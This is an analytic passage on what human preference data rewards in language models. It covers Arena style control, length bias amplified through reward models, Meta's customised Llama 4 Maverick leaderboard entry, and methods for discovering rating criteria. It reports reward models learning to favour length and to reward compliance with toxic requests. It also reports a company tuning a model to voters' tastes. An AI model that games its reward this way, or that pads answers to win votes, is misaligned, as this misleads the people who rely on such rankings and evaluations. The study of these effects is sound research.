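Length matters most. If the features are in standard deviations, as "normalised" usually implies, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That is about 43 points on the standard Elo scale, more than the 26 points that separated the first and tenth models on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

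The weight on lists more than triples when the regression omits length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A researcher who counted only Markdown would conclude that voters care much more about lists than the full regression suggests.

### Which models moved

The table shows how style control changed the overall ranks of some models. Models share a rank when the votes can't reliably separate them.

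| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two "mini" models, cheaper versions of larger ones, had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both fell well below it. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. However, its overall rank didn't change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

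Markdown affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did, even though length has the larger weight. A model's change in rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' and how close their scores are.

Style may not be the only reason GPT-4o mini did so well. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Since refusals are usually short, part of the weight on length may reflect voters' dislike of refusals.

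### How training can amplify a preference for length

A mild preference for longer answers can have a large effect once developers train a system on it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Long Way to Go*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to questions. Stack ranks answers on technical forums by upvotes, and RLCD contains pairs of answers, one of which a language model wrote to be better than the other.

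In WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. But a reward model trained on those judgements gave scores that had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with this reward model then increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens.

To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after training by length. They compared the rewards within each group, then averaged the differences. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning.

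| Dataset | Share of reward gain within length groups | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that didn't depend on content thus did about as well as one learned from preferences. The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the share was 15%. Language models also replaced human judges, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour longer answers.

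But that bias can't explain the whole result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The model trained on length alone did better, even though its answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them by being more descriptive.

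Training can also improve answers without lengthening them. On Stack, the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers did not win more often. Answers from the resulting model averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. After the same balancing on WebGPT, the reward model was 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing.

Later evidence supports the concern about automated judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. People's preference for length varies across datasets. Preferred answers in HH-RLHF were barely longer than rejected ones, but the effect was large on Showdown, a voting platform run by the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the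 other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These are raw rates, so they also reflect any tendency for better models to write more.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta released to the public lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Many users had assumed the two versions were the same.

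In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025), the site said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. The site released more than 2,000 of the contested votes for public review, added the public version of the model to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies.

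According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimised version and that the company experiments with many variants. The article notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included "Experimental". But visitors saw no notice that the score did not apply to the model they could download. AI News reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

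Meta's customisation may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style, so the gap between the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of style. A regression Arena published later that month is more informative. It added the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, as labelled by a Google model, to the style features. With these added, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. The style features therefore accounted for some of Maverick's lead, though they could also have been proxies for quality.

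Private testing may also have contributed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested as many as 27 models privately on the site in one month before the Llama 4 release. Choosing the variant that scores highest with voters is a form of best-of-n sampling, with voters serving as the reward model. The winner's score may partly reflect luck and voters' particular tastes. The site replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but a company can still choose which variant to release.

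### What the site does now

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a partial remedy from September 2025, which marks the score of a model that was tested anonymously and then released as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. New votes reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct for a company tuning the model to voters' tastes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a model tested under a codename joins the public leaderboard only if the company releases it and it meets the site's policy.

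Arena publishes rankings both with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. In late October 2026, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent listing, described the style-controlled ranking as the default for text. But Arena made the uncontrolled ranking the default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style affected search votes differently. A style weight fitted to ordinary chats would therefore have been wrong for search votes.

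In May 2026, the site added two more corrections after it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. The site now also ranks AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, partly by users' actions, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt.

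### A bias or a real preference

Voters who favour long, well-formatted answers may be mistaking presentation for quality. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowdworkers, experts and language models, and found the judges too forgiving of factual errors compared with faults of style. If a company can climb the ranking by adding headings and emojis, the ranking is also a poor guide to what its model can do. On this view, the site should remove the effect of style from its ranking.

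The opposing view is that style is part of what makes an answer good. Headings can help a reader find the relevant part, and a longer answer may explain a step that a shorter one skips. Users also sometimes ask for a particular style. In the Arena's analysis of tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the site attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

Whether to use a ranking corrected for formatting depends partly on the reader's purpose. Scale AI found that OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through its programming interface, and that correcting for Markdown raised its rank from ninth to fifth. The uncorrected rank is more relevant to someone who will chat with o3 through that interface and read the plain text, while the corrected rank is more useful to a developer who plans to reformat the answers.

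The regression can't show which view is right. In an invented example, model A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's on average, and A wins 56% of the votes. With LMSYS's weight on length, style control would erase A's lead. That would be right if A padded its answers and voters preferred the extra length, but wrong if A showed its working and voters preferred its answers because they could follow the reasoning. The regression uses only the models' names, the style counts and the votes, which could be identical in both cases. LMSYS itself cites step-by-step reasoning as an example of what could make an answer both longer and better.

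Including the models' identities doesn't solve this problem. A model's score reflects the average quality of its answers, but its longer answers may be better than its shorter ones. If so, the weight on length includes some of that difference in quality, and style control penalises any model that writes long answers.

The same problem arises with waiting time, which Scale AI also included in its regression. Answers that took longer to load tended to win. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of deeper thought. But the slower answers may sometimes have been better, since Scale AI also found that models with extended thinking, which usually respond more slowly, did better on harder prompts. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh. If the extra thinking improved its answers, the correction removed a real advantage.

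LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. These could show whether headings cause people to vote for an answer, but not whether headings should affect votes. Position on the screen clearly should not, since an answer is no better for being on the left. For headings, researchers could test whether people understand the same text better, and notice more of its mistakes, when it has them. A preference for headings would be reasonable if readers learned more from the formatted version, but not if they only felt better informed.

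## Criteria discovered from the data instead of chosen

LMSYS could estimate a weight for headings because someone had thought to count them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to find criteria without a list chosen in advance. The method searches a dataset for recurring differences between paired answers, names those differences, and then tests which of them predict raters' choices.

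They applied it to seven datasets and concentrated on five: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM and a later version of the Reddit data in SHP. The Reddit data uses upvotes in place of preference judgements. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, rated by about 1,400 people.

### Finding the features first and naming them second

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting B's embedding from A's gives a numerical description of how the two answers differ, but people can't read it. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited stock of parts:

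e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a direction that the network reuses for every pair in the dataset. Each z is a feature, positive if A shows more of some property and negative if B does. On average, only about four of the 32 features are nonzero for a given pair. This reflects the researchers' assumption that two answers differ in only a few of the possible ways. The network gets no information about which answer the rater chose.

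In the second step, GPT-5 names the features. It reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the answers differ, such as "emphasizes sustainability". Movva and colleagues repeat this to get five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits it better, or that neither does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity for each feature and discard the feature if that correlation isn't statistically significant.

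About 20 of the 32 features passed this test in the average dataset. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, only about five passed. But the test is lenient, since with 300 pairs a correlation of roughly 0.18 is enough to pass. The mean correlation was 0.33, so many descriptions fit their features only loosely. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading the underlying pairs.

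The third step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, which the researchers include for much the same reason that LMSYS controlled for style. They convert β into a change in win rate by comparing pairs in which A shows more of the feature with pairs in which B does. A change of −31 percentage points therefore means a fall from about 65.5% to 34.5%, not from 50% to 19%. The effects of different features can't be added, because each regression includes only one feature. On Arena, "refuses user's request" (−31 points) and "cautious, noncommittal framing" (−21 points) probably describe many of the same answers.

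This procedure still involves a prior over criteria, because researchers choose how many features there are and how many can be active at once, even though they no longer choose the names. On Community Alignment, going from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72. Across all seven datasets, the increase did not improve prediction, so the data don't determine how long the list should be. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which describes a similar method, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what can be predicted from embeddings. *From Weights to Words* (2026) explicitly assumes that a relatively small set of factors drives preferences in many everyday choices.

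Some researchers have gone back to choosing names in advance. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains a similar network on a reward model's internal activity, but reserves one feature for each of a fixed list of attributes, such as length and sycophancy. It does this because a sparse decomposition alone doesn't determine which feature represents which attribute.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a property that varies between the paired answers, so raters' choices could reveal whether they care about it. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, the choices can't show whether raters value politeness. An expressed preference is a property that predicts raters' choices.

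PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the discovered criteria depend on where the answers come from. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers are fairly similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or mention social justice.

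A criterion can therefore be missing from a discovered list because the answers did not vary in a way that let raters act on it. The result is the same as when a researcher fails to think of a criterion, but this problem is easier to detect. A developer can check whether the answers vary in the intended ways before paying anyone to judge them.

### Two-thirds of the predictable signal

Movva and colleagues tested how well the features together predict raters' choices, compared with two less interpretable models: a regression on the full embedding differences, and a black-box reward model fine-tuned from a language model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC for each, and the last column gives the share of the reward model's improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) that the discovered features achieved.

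| Dataset | Discovered features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain, a strong result for 32 numbers that are mostly zero for any given pair. But the results varied widely by dataset. The features did almost as well as the black-box model on Arena but missed most of what it had learned on HH-RLHF.

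Most of the missing third is lost in the embeddings, before the autoencoder is applied. The full embeddings achieve only 77% of the reward model's gain, a loss of about 23 percentage points. Replacing them with 32 features loses another 10. One likely reason for the first loss is that the embeddings cover only the answers, whereas the reward model also takes the prompt as input. Adding the prompt's embedding made little difference. On HH-RLHF, however, letting the prompt and answer embeddings interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below 0.789.

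HH-RLHF also allows a rough comparison with lists chosen in advance. If the scores are approximately normally distributed, an AUC of 0.587 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%. Go and colleagues' hand-picked features reached 68.9% on this dataset, and Sharma and colleagues' reached 71.3% on its helpfulness part. The samples differ, but noisier data can't easily explain the gap, because the reward model's AUC of 0.789 converts to about 71%, close to the accuracy of earlier black-box models. The fixed lists probably did better because a language model read the whole conversation before scoring each criterion. On this dataset, how researchers measured the features may have mattered more than whether they chose or discovered them.

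The figures also come from the autoencoder's numerical features, not from scores based on their descriptions. The descriptions match the features only loosely, so judging answers by the published names might predict fewer choices correctly. The AUC of 0.672 is therefore stronger evidence that preferences are simple than that the names describe them accurately.

Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They reasoned that correctness might dominate raters' choices on those prompts and that embeddings were unlikely to represent it. This is sensible for a study of subjective preferences, but it means the study can't show that raters don't care about truth, even though none of the published features measures whether an answer's facts are right.

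Features from a different source might help. *SparseRM* (2025) applied an autoencoder to the internal activity of Gemma 2, a Google language model, instead of to text embeddings. Four of the ten features most useful for separating true from false answers concerned the correctness of statements, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks".

### Raters in different datasets want opposite things

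Across the datasets, raters consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and favored structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

Because each dataset's autoencoder learns its own features, the feature weights can't be compared directly across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features and had a language model label 10,000 random pairs from each dataset for all 12. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but on PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment raters disliked them.

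The conflict over refusals has the clearest consequences for safety. On Arena, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any discovered feature. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

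These raters may differ less than they appear to, because they were answering different questions. Arena visitors vote for whichever answer they like, whereas roughly half of HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's harmfulness task, where the less harmful reply counts as the preferred one. The same person could easily vote against a refusal on Arena and mark the compliant answer as harmful in Anthropic's task.

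A developer could use one list of criteria for all five datasets, but a weight for humour or refusals fitted to one dataset would sometimes have the wrong sign in another. These differences also matter for black-box models, since developers often train them on mixtures of such datasets. If one part of the mixture rewards refusals and another penalises them, how the model scores refusals may depend on how much of each part the developer included.

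*Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces an open-source toolkit that lets developers make this kind of comparison for personality traits. The paper uses it to examine which traits PRISM, Arena and a third dataset encourage, and how the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick differ in personality.

### Why raters seemed to dislike sustainability

On Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs for an explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which made hostility to environmental concerns seem unlikely.

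In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The preferred answer suggests a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one says sustainability should come first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner asks for help building a website. The rejected answer begins with the environmental impact of being online and recommends a web host that runs on renewable energy. These raters may care a great deal about the environment and still want an answer to their question.

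The way the answers were produced makes this explanation more plausible. The model had instructions to express diverse values, so it could give an environmental slant to a question that wasn't about the environment. The autoencoder compared only the answers, so it could detect that one of them discussed sustainability, but not whether the user had asked about it.

An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose that emphasising sustainability raises the win rate by 10 points when it is relevant to the question and lowers it by 40 points when it isn't. If it is relevant in 10% of pairs, the average effect is

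0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−40) = −35 points

A regression without the prompt would show a strong dislike of sustainability, even though these raters like it whenever it is relevant. Relevance explains their choices, and the discovered name describes only the most common way answers were irrelevant. Raters also tended to reject answers that emphasised technology, community ties or spiritual reflection, perhaps for a similar reason, since all of these could distract from a practical question.

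Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect. Its size varied with raters' politics and country, which suggests that attitudes to sustainability also matter. A direct test would use only prompts where sustainability is relevant. Movva and colleagues based their interpretation on reading examples. They also warn that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them.

The correlation could still cause harm. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who ask how to reduce their emissions. Similarly, raters on HH-RLHF marked down answers that expressed doubt or deflected the question. They may have wanted a useful answer, but a model could learn from their choices never to admit doubt.

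### Raters' explanations and individual tastes

Movva and colleagues checked their features against explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for why they preferred an answer. These explanations had not been used to find or name the features. For 5,000 choices, a language model judged whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the four features most active in that pair of answers. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

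In a typical match, a rater who preferred a cycling itinerary wrote that the list format made the route easier to follow, and one of the active features concerned lists. This supports the claim that the features describe differences people notice, but it is weaker evidence that those differences determined the choice. Active features are defined as the ones on which the two answers differ, so a rater who only described the chosen answer would tend to mention them too. The model also counted a match regardless of direction, so a feature about avoiding a topic could match an explanation that praised the topic. Raters can also be wrong about their own reasons, as the stocking shoppers were.

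Community Alignment also records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the weights vary between people. They assumed that each rater's weight for a feature comes from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. Weights varied by far the most for the use of paragraphs instead of lists, with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Most raters preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. For sustainability, the mean was −0.28 and the standard deviation was 0.22, which imply that about one rater in ten favoured answers that emphasised it.

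When the weight on paragraphs was adjusted to each rater using up to 16 of their conversations, predictions of their other choices improved by at most about one point of AUC. The gain is small, but it comes from changing a single weight. The researchers suggest that developers personalise only features of this kind, because adapting answers to a user's politics could create an echo chamber.

### Relabelling the unsafe choices

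Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned. They took the Arena pairs with the strongest values of the feature, reversed the recorded choices so the refusal counted as the winner, and trained a new reward model. They then tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%.

The reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions, far worse than guessing. After the researchers reversed 1,000 of the choices and retrained it, the model scored 46.2%. Its performance on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. The experiment gives causal evidence that training on these votes led the model to reward unsafe answers, which the regression alone could not show. The experiment doesn't show why people voted as they did. A full test would also check whether the retrained model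 rewards needless refusals and whether an assistant trained with it behaves more safely.

When the researchers recalculated the Arena scores with the same change, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Reversing the votes makes the data a less accurate record of what voters wanted. Movva and colleagues did it because they judged that a model should not learn to comply with toxic requests, even if voters prefer compliance. The discovered feature helped them find the relevant votes, but their reason for reversing them did not come from the data.

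### Inverse Constitutional AI

An earlier method relies on a language model to propose the criteria. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They start with people's choices and look for a constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

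agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes when following c)

Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, together with the rater's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It picks one at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, choosing the answer the principle favours or marking the principle as irrelevant.
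5. The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by the number of correct choices minus the number of incorrect ones and keeps the best, usually five.

To test a constitution, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and measured how often the model reproduced the original choices. For comparison, they asked the same model to pick the better answer without a constitution. They used synthetic datasets that each followed three known rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs, and AlpacaEval, which contains 648 human judgements of answers to general requests. They also reversed AlpacaEval's labels to see whether the method could recover preferences the model doesn't share.

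| Data | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Synthetic, ordinary values | 100% | 92% |
| Synthetic, ordinary values reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval reversed | 27% | 66% |

The first row shows that the method can recover simple rules, although the researchers tested the synthetic constitutions on the same pairs they came from. The AlpacaEval results come from new pairs but are harder to interpret. With the original labels, the model did slightly worse with the constitution than without it. A language model can already predict human preferences fairly well without a constitution, so 68% accuracy doesn't show that five principles explain the choices. The model may be relying on what it learned in training where the principles don't settle a choice.

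The reversed labels seem to avoid this problem, but Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles favouring bad answers may put the model into an "opposite persona", so that it picks the worse answer even on pairs the principles don't cover. Reversing the model's ordinary choices gave 72%, better than the constitution's 66%. The model may have needed to learn little more from the constitution than to choose the answer it would normally reject.

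The result also depends on which model applies the principles. GPT-3.5 reproduced only 39% of the reversed AlpacaEval choices using constitutions that worked well for GPT-4o. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) made the individual principles more accurate and more widely applicable, but average agreement with the original choices rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%. Its explanation is that the outcome depends on how the principles interact and which model applies them.

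There is also no single correct constitution. Two of the AlpacaEval runs, on different random samples, produced lists of five principles that shared only two. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that many lists may explain the same choices equally well and that the principles may not be the ones raters used. Dawes similarly found that different sets of weights can predict about equally well.

Even the wording of a principle can come from the method. Both of those AlpacaEval constitutions include a rule to select the answer that "includes redundant information", which hardly anyone would give as a reason. In one of the two prompts for proposing principles, the language model was told that the aim was to find bad answers and to propose rules that select for bad traits. A preference for fuller answers could therefore appear on the list as a preference for redundancy, which would fit the raters'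 choices about equally well but make their judgment look worse.

Findeis and colleagues also tested principles on about 13,000 choices from three datasets and found that preferences differed between the datasets. Selecting the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched people's choices in 58% of the PRISM cases where it applied, but in only 41% of the Arena cases. Movva and colleagues found similar conflicts using a different method.

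Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten criteria from each on five datasets. After controlling for length and the method's other criteria, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly and with specifics. They did not capture the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers and for Markdown, or the apparent dislike of sustainability on Community Alignment. One likely reason is that a language model explaining a single pair gives a reason that sounds sensible for that pair, whereas the autoencoder finds differences that recur across the dataset.

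The count of significant features is only one measure of success, and the developers of one of the methods ran this comparison. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles did better than the features when the researchers put both into the same regression. Inverse Constitutional AI can also find a preference for formatting on Arena. When Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles instead of keeping only the top few, one was to prefer numbered lists, and it correctly predicted the winner in 62% of the Arena pairs where it applied.

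## Asking raters for their own criteria

Movva, Findeis and their colleagues inferred criteria from raters' choices, but researchers can also ask raters what they wanted. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

Each participant read up to 20 requests from an imaginary user, most of them on contested subjects such as universal basic income. For each request, they ranked four answers, then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A negative number meant that an answer should avoid something, and a larger number meant that the participant cared more about it. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these additions, so only the person who wrote each one rated it.

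The answers were meant to divide people. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same study, a model wrote most of them to represent different opinions about the best reply, so the participants' criteria probably concern values and balance more than, say, length. Participants wrote their criteria just after making a choice, when their reasons were still fresh, although people can misreport their reasons even then.

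### From 15,000 criteria to four per prompt

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" or a demand that an answer stay neutral and also take a side. This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The full rubric for a prompt contains all its remaining criteria, 15.4 on average. If six of those were ready-made, participants wrote about nine.

The criteria for a single prompt can conflict. One user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full rubric includes these criteria, all with positive average ratings:

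| Criterion | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Give only the economic advantages, without moral or religious comment | Narrows it |
| Include the Islamic context that explains the practice | Adds religion |
| Point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women | Adds criticism |

No answer can satisfy all three. Two opposing criteria can both have high ratings because different people can write them and each give their own a 10.

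Hitzig and colleagues also produced a core version of the rubrics to make them coherent. With help from a language model and human reviewers, they reworded every criterion as something an answer should do, merged duplicates, and kept up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings for each prompt. About 95% of prompts had four. For the polygyny prompt, the core criteria are a neutral and respectful tone, economic advantages with sources, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies.

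The core includes gender equality and drops the request to discuss only economics, so people who wanted a narrow answer didn't get one. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant views among participants. Ranking criteria by average rating can also favour individuals, since one enthusiastic author can give a criterion a higher average than 16 people would. The request for analogies may have had wide support or come from one person.

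A core score is simply the share of core criteria that an answer meets. For the full rubric, each criterion an answer meets contributes

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the researchers divide the total by the highest achievable score. Sixteen raters therefore double a criterion's contribution. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average counts for 10 points, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10.

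### Testing the rubrics on new answers

Hitzig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 140 of the prompts with new answers and 982 raters. Of the raters, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. Each rater ranked three answers per prompt: the original crowd favourite, a language model's rewrite of it to meet more of the rubric's criteria, and the model's rewrite of it for general helpfulness and clarity without the rubric.

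When two answers had different scores, both returning and new raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, whichever rubric was used. The researchers also averaged the raters' rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt. The full rubric agreed with the crowd ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core rubric on 76%.

Agreement is higher with the crowd than with individuals because averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters. If 70% of raters prefer answer A, a score that favours A matches 70% of their choices but ranks the two answers as the crowd does.

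The post shows how often raters agreed with one another as a line on a chart, without stating the figure, but the other results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that on every pair a share m of raters prefers the answer the crowd ranks higher. A score that matches the crowd on 75% of pairs then matches individual raters at a rate of

0.75m + 0.25(1 − m)

If that rate is 61%, m is 0.72, and two raters would agree about 60% of the time. The best possible accuracy (the noise ceiling) would then be 72%, about 11 percentage points above the rubrics' accuracy. The gap would be smaller if the rubrics do best on pairs where most raters agree. They probably do, since larger differences in score predicted choices more reliably.

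The core rubric did about as well as the full one with roughly a quarter as many criteria. But a score based on four yes-or-no criteria can take only five values, so many pairs of answers may tie. The 60% figure excludes ties, so the core rubric may have been tested on easier pairs.

The choice of test answers matters more. A language model had rewritten one of the three answers to satisfy the rubric and another to be clearer and more helpful. If the crowd always preferred both rewrites to the original, a score that did the same but ranked the two rewrites at random would match the crowd on 83% of pairs, without using any of the specific criteria that distinguish the rewrites. The comparison between the two rewrites is the most informative, but the overall figures combine it with the two easier comparisons.

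The rubrics did worse on the four original answers, where the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core on 58%. This is surprising because participants had written their criteria after reading those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two tests because the original answers had a wider range of scores, but a wider range should have made the task easier. More likely, the rewrites differed in general quality, which is easier to detect with a rubric than which of several opinions the crowd will prefer.

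Hitzig and colleagues call the rubrics "necessarily incomplete and uneven in quality" and warn that the ready-made criteria shown as examples may have influenced what participants thought to ask for. A study could measure this effect by asking half the participants for criteria before showing them any examples.

### When the criteria depend on the prompt

These results suggest that a few criteria can explain much of people's preferences between responses to a given prompt. That is a weaker claim than that one short list works for every prompt. The core rubrics have four criteria for most of the 986 prompts, and nearly 3,900 criteria in total.

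A context-conditioned preference model expresses the difference by letting each weight depend on the prompt, x:

P(A beats B) = σ(w₁(x)d₁ + w₂(x)d₂ + … + wₙ(x)dₙ)

Earlier studies with fixed lists assumed that each w is the same for every prompt. In a prompt-specific rubric, by contrast, a criterion has a weight of zero outside its own prompt. Letting weights vary by prompt would solve the problem that Movva and colleagues found with sustainability, which could count in an answer's favour when the user asked about it and against it otherwise.

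This flexibility makes it harder to predict choices on new requests. A researcher who estimates one weight for honesty can apply it to requests nobody has seen before, whereas a rubric about polygyny in Senegal doesn't apply to the next request, so someone has to write another. Hitzig and colleagues tested new answers and new raters, but only on prompts that already had rubrics.

Prompt-specific criteria may also be less varied than they look. The rubrics for polygyny and universal basic income both require sourced evidence, and several rubrics require a neutral tone. People may hold a fairly short list of general standards and apply each one differently depending on the request. To test this, researchers could score the same answers with four general criteria and measure the loss in accuracy.

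In the earlier report, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the original answers according to the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time. The Model Spec is much longer than ten words, but it applies to every prompt. The 80% figure may not measure the same thing as the 61% for the full rubrics. GPT-5 had also learned about human preferences in training, so its rankings may not have been based on the document alone. Still, the result gives no sign that people's choices require separate criteria for each prompt.

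Neither document treats the participants' criteria as a standard that a model must meet. OpenAI adopted some of the Model Spec changes that participants' views suggested and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also notes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing, for example, more permissive rules on erotica against children's safety. Hitzig and colleagues warn that training a model to raise its rubric score could produce long answers that address the criteria only superficially. They value named criteria because critics can object to one, remove it and check whether the ranking of models changes.

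### Criteria drift

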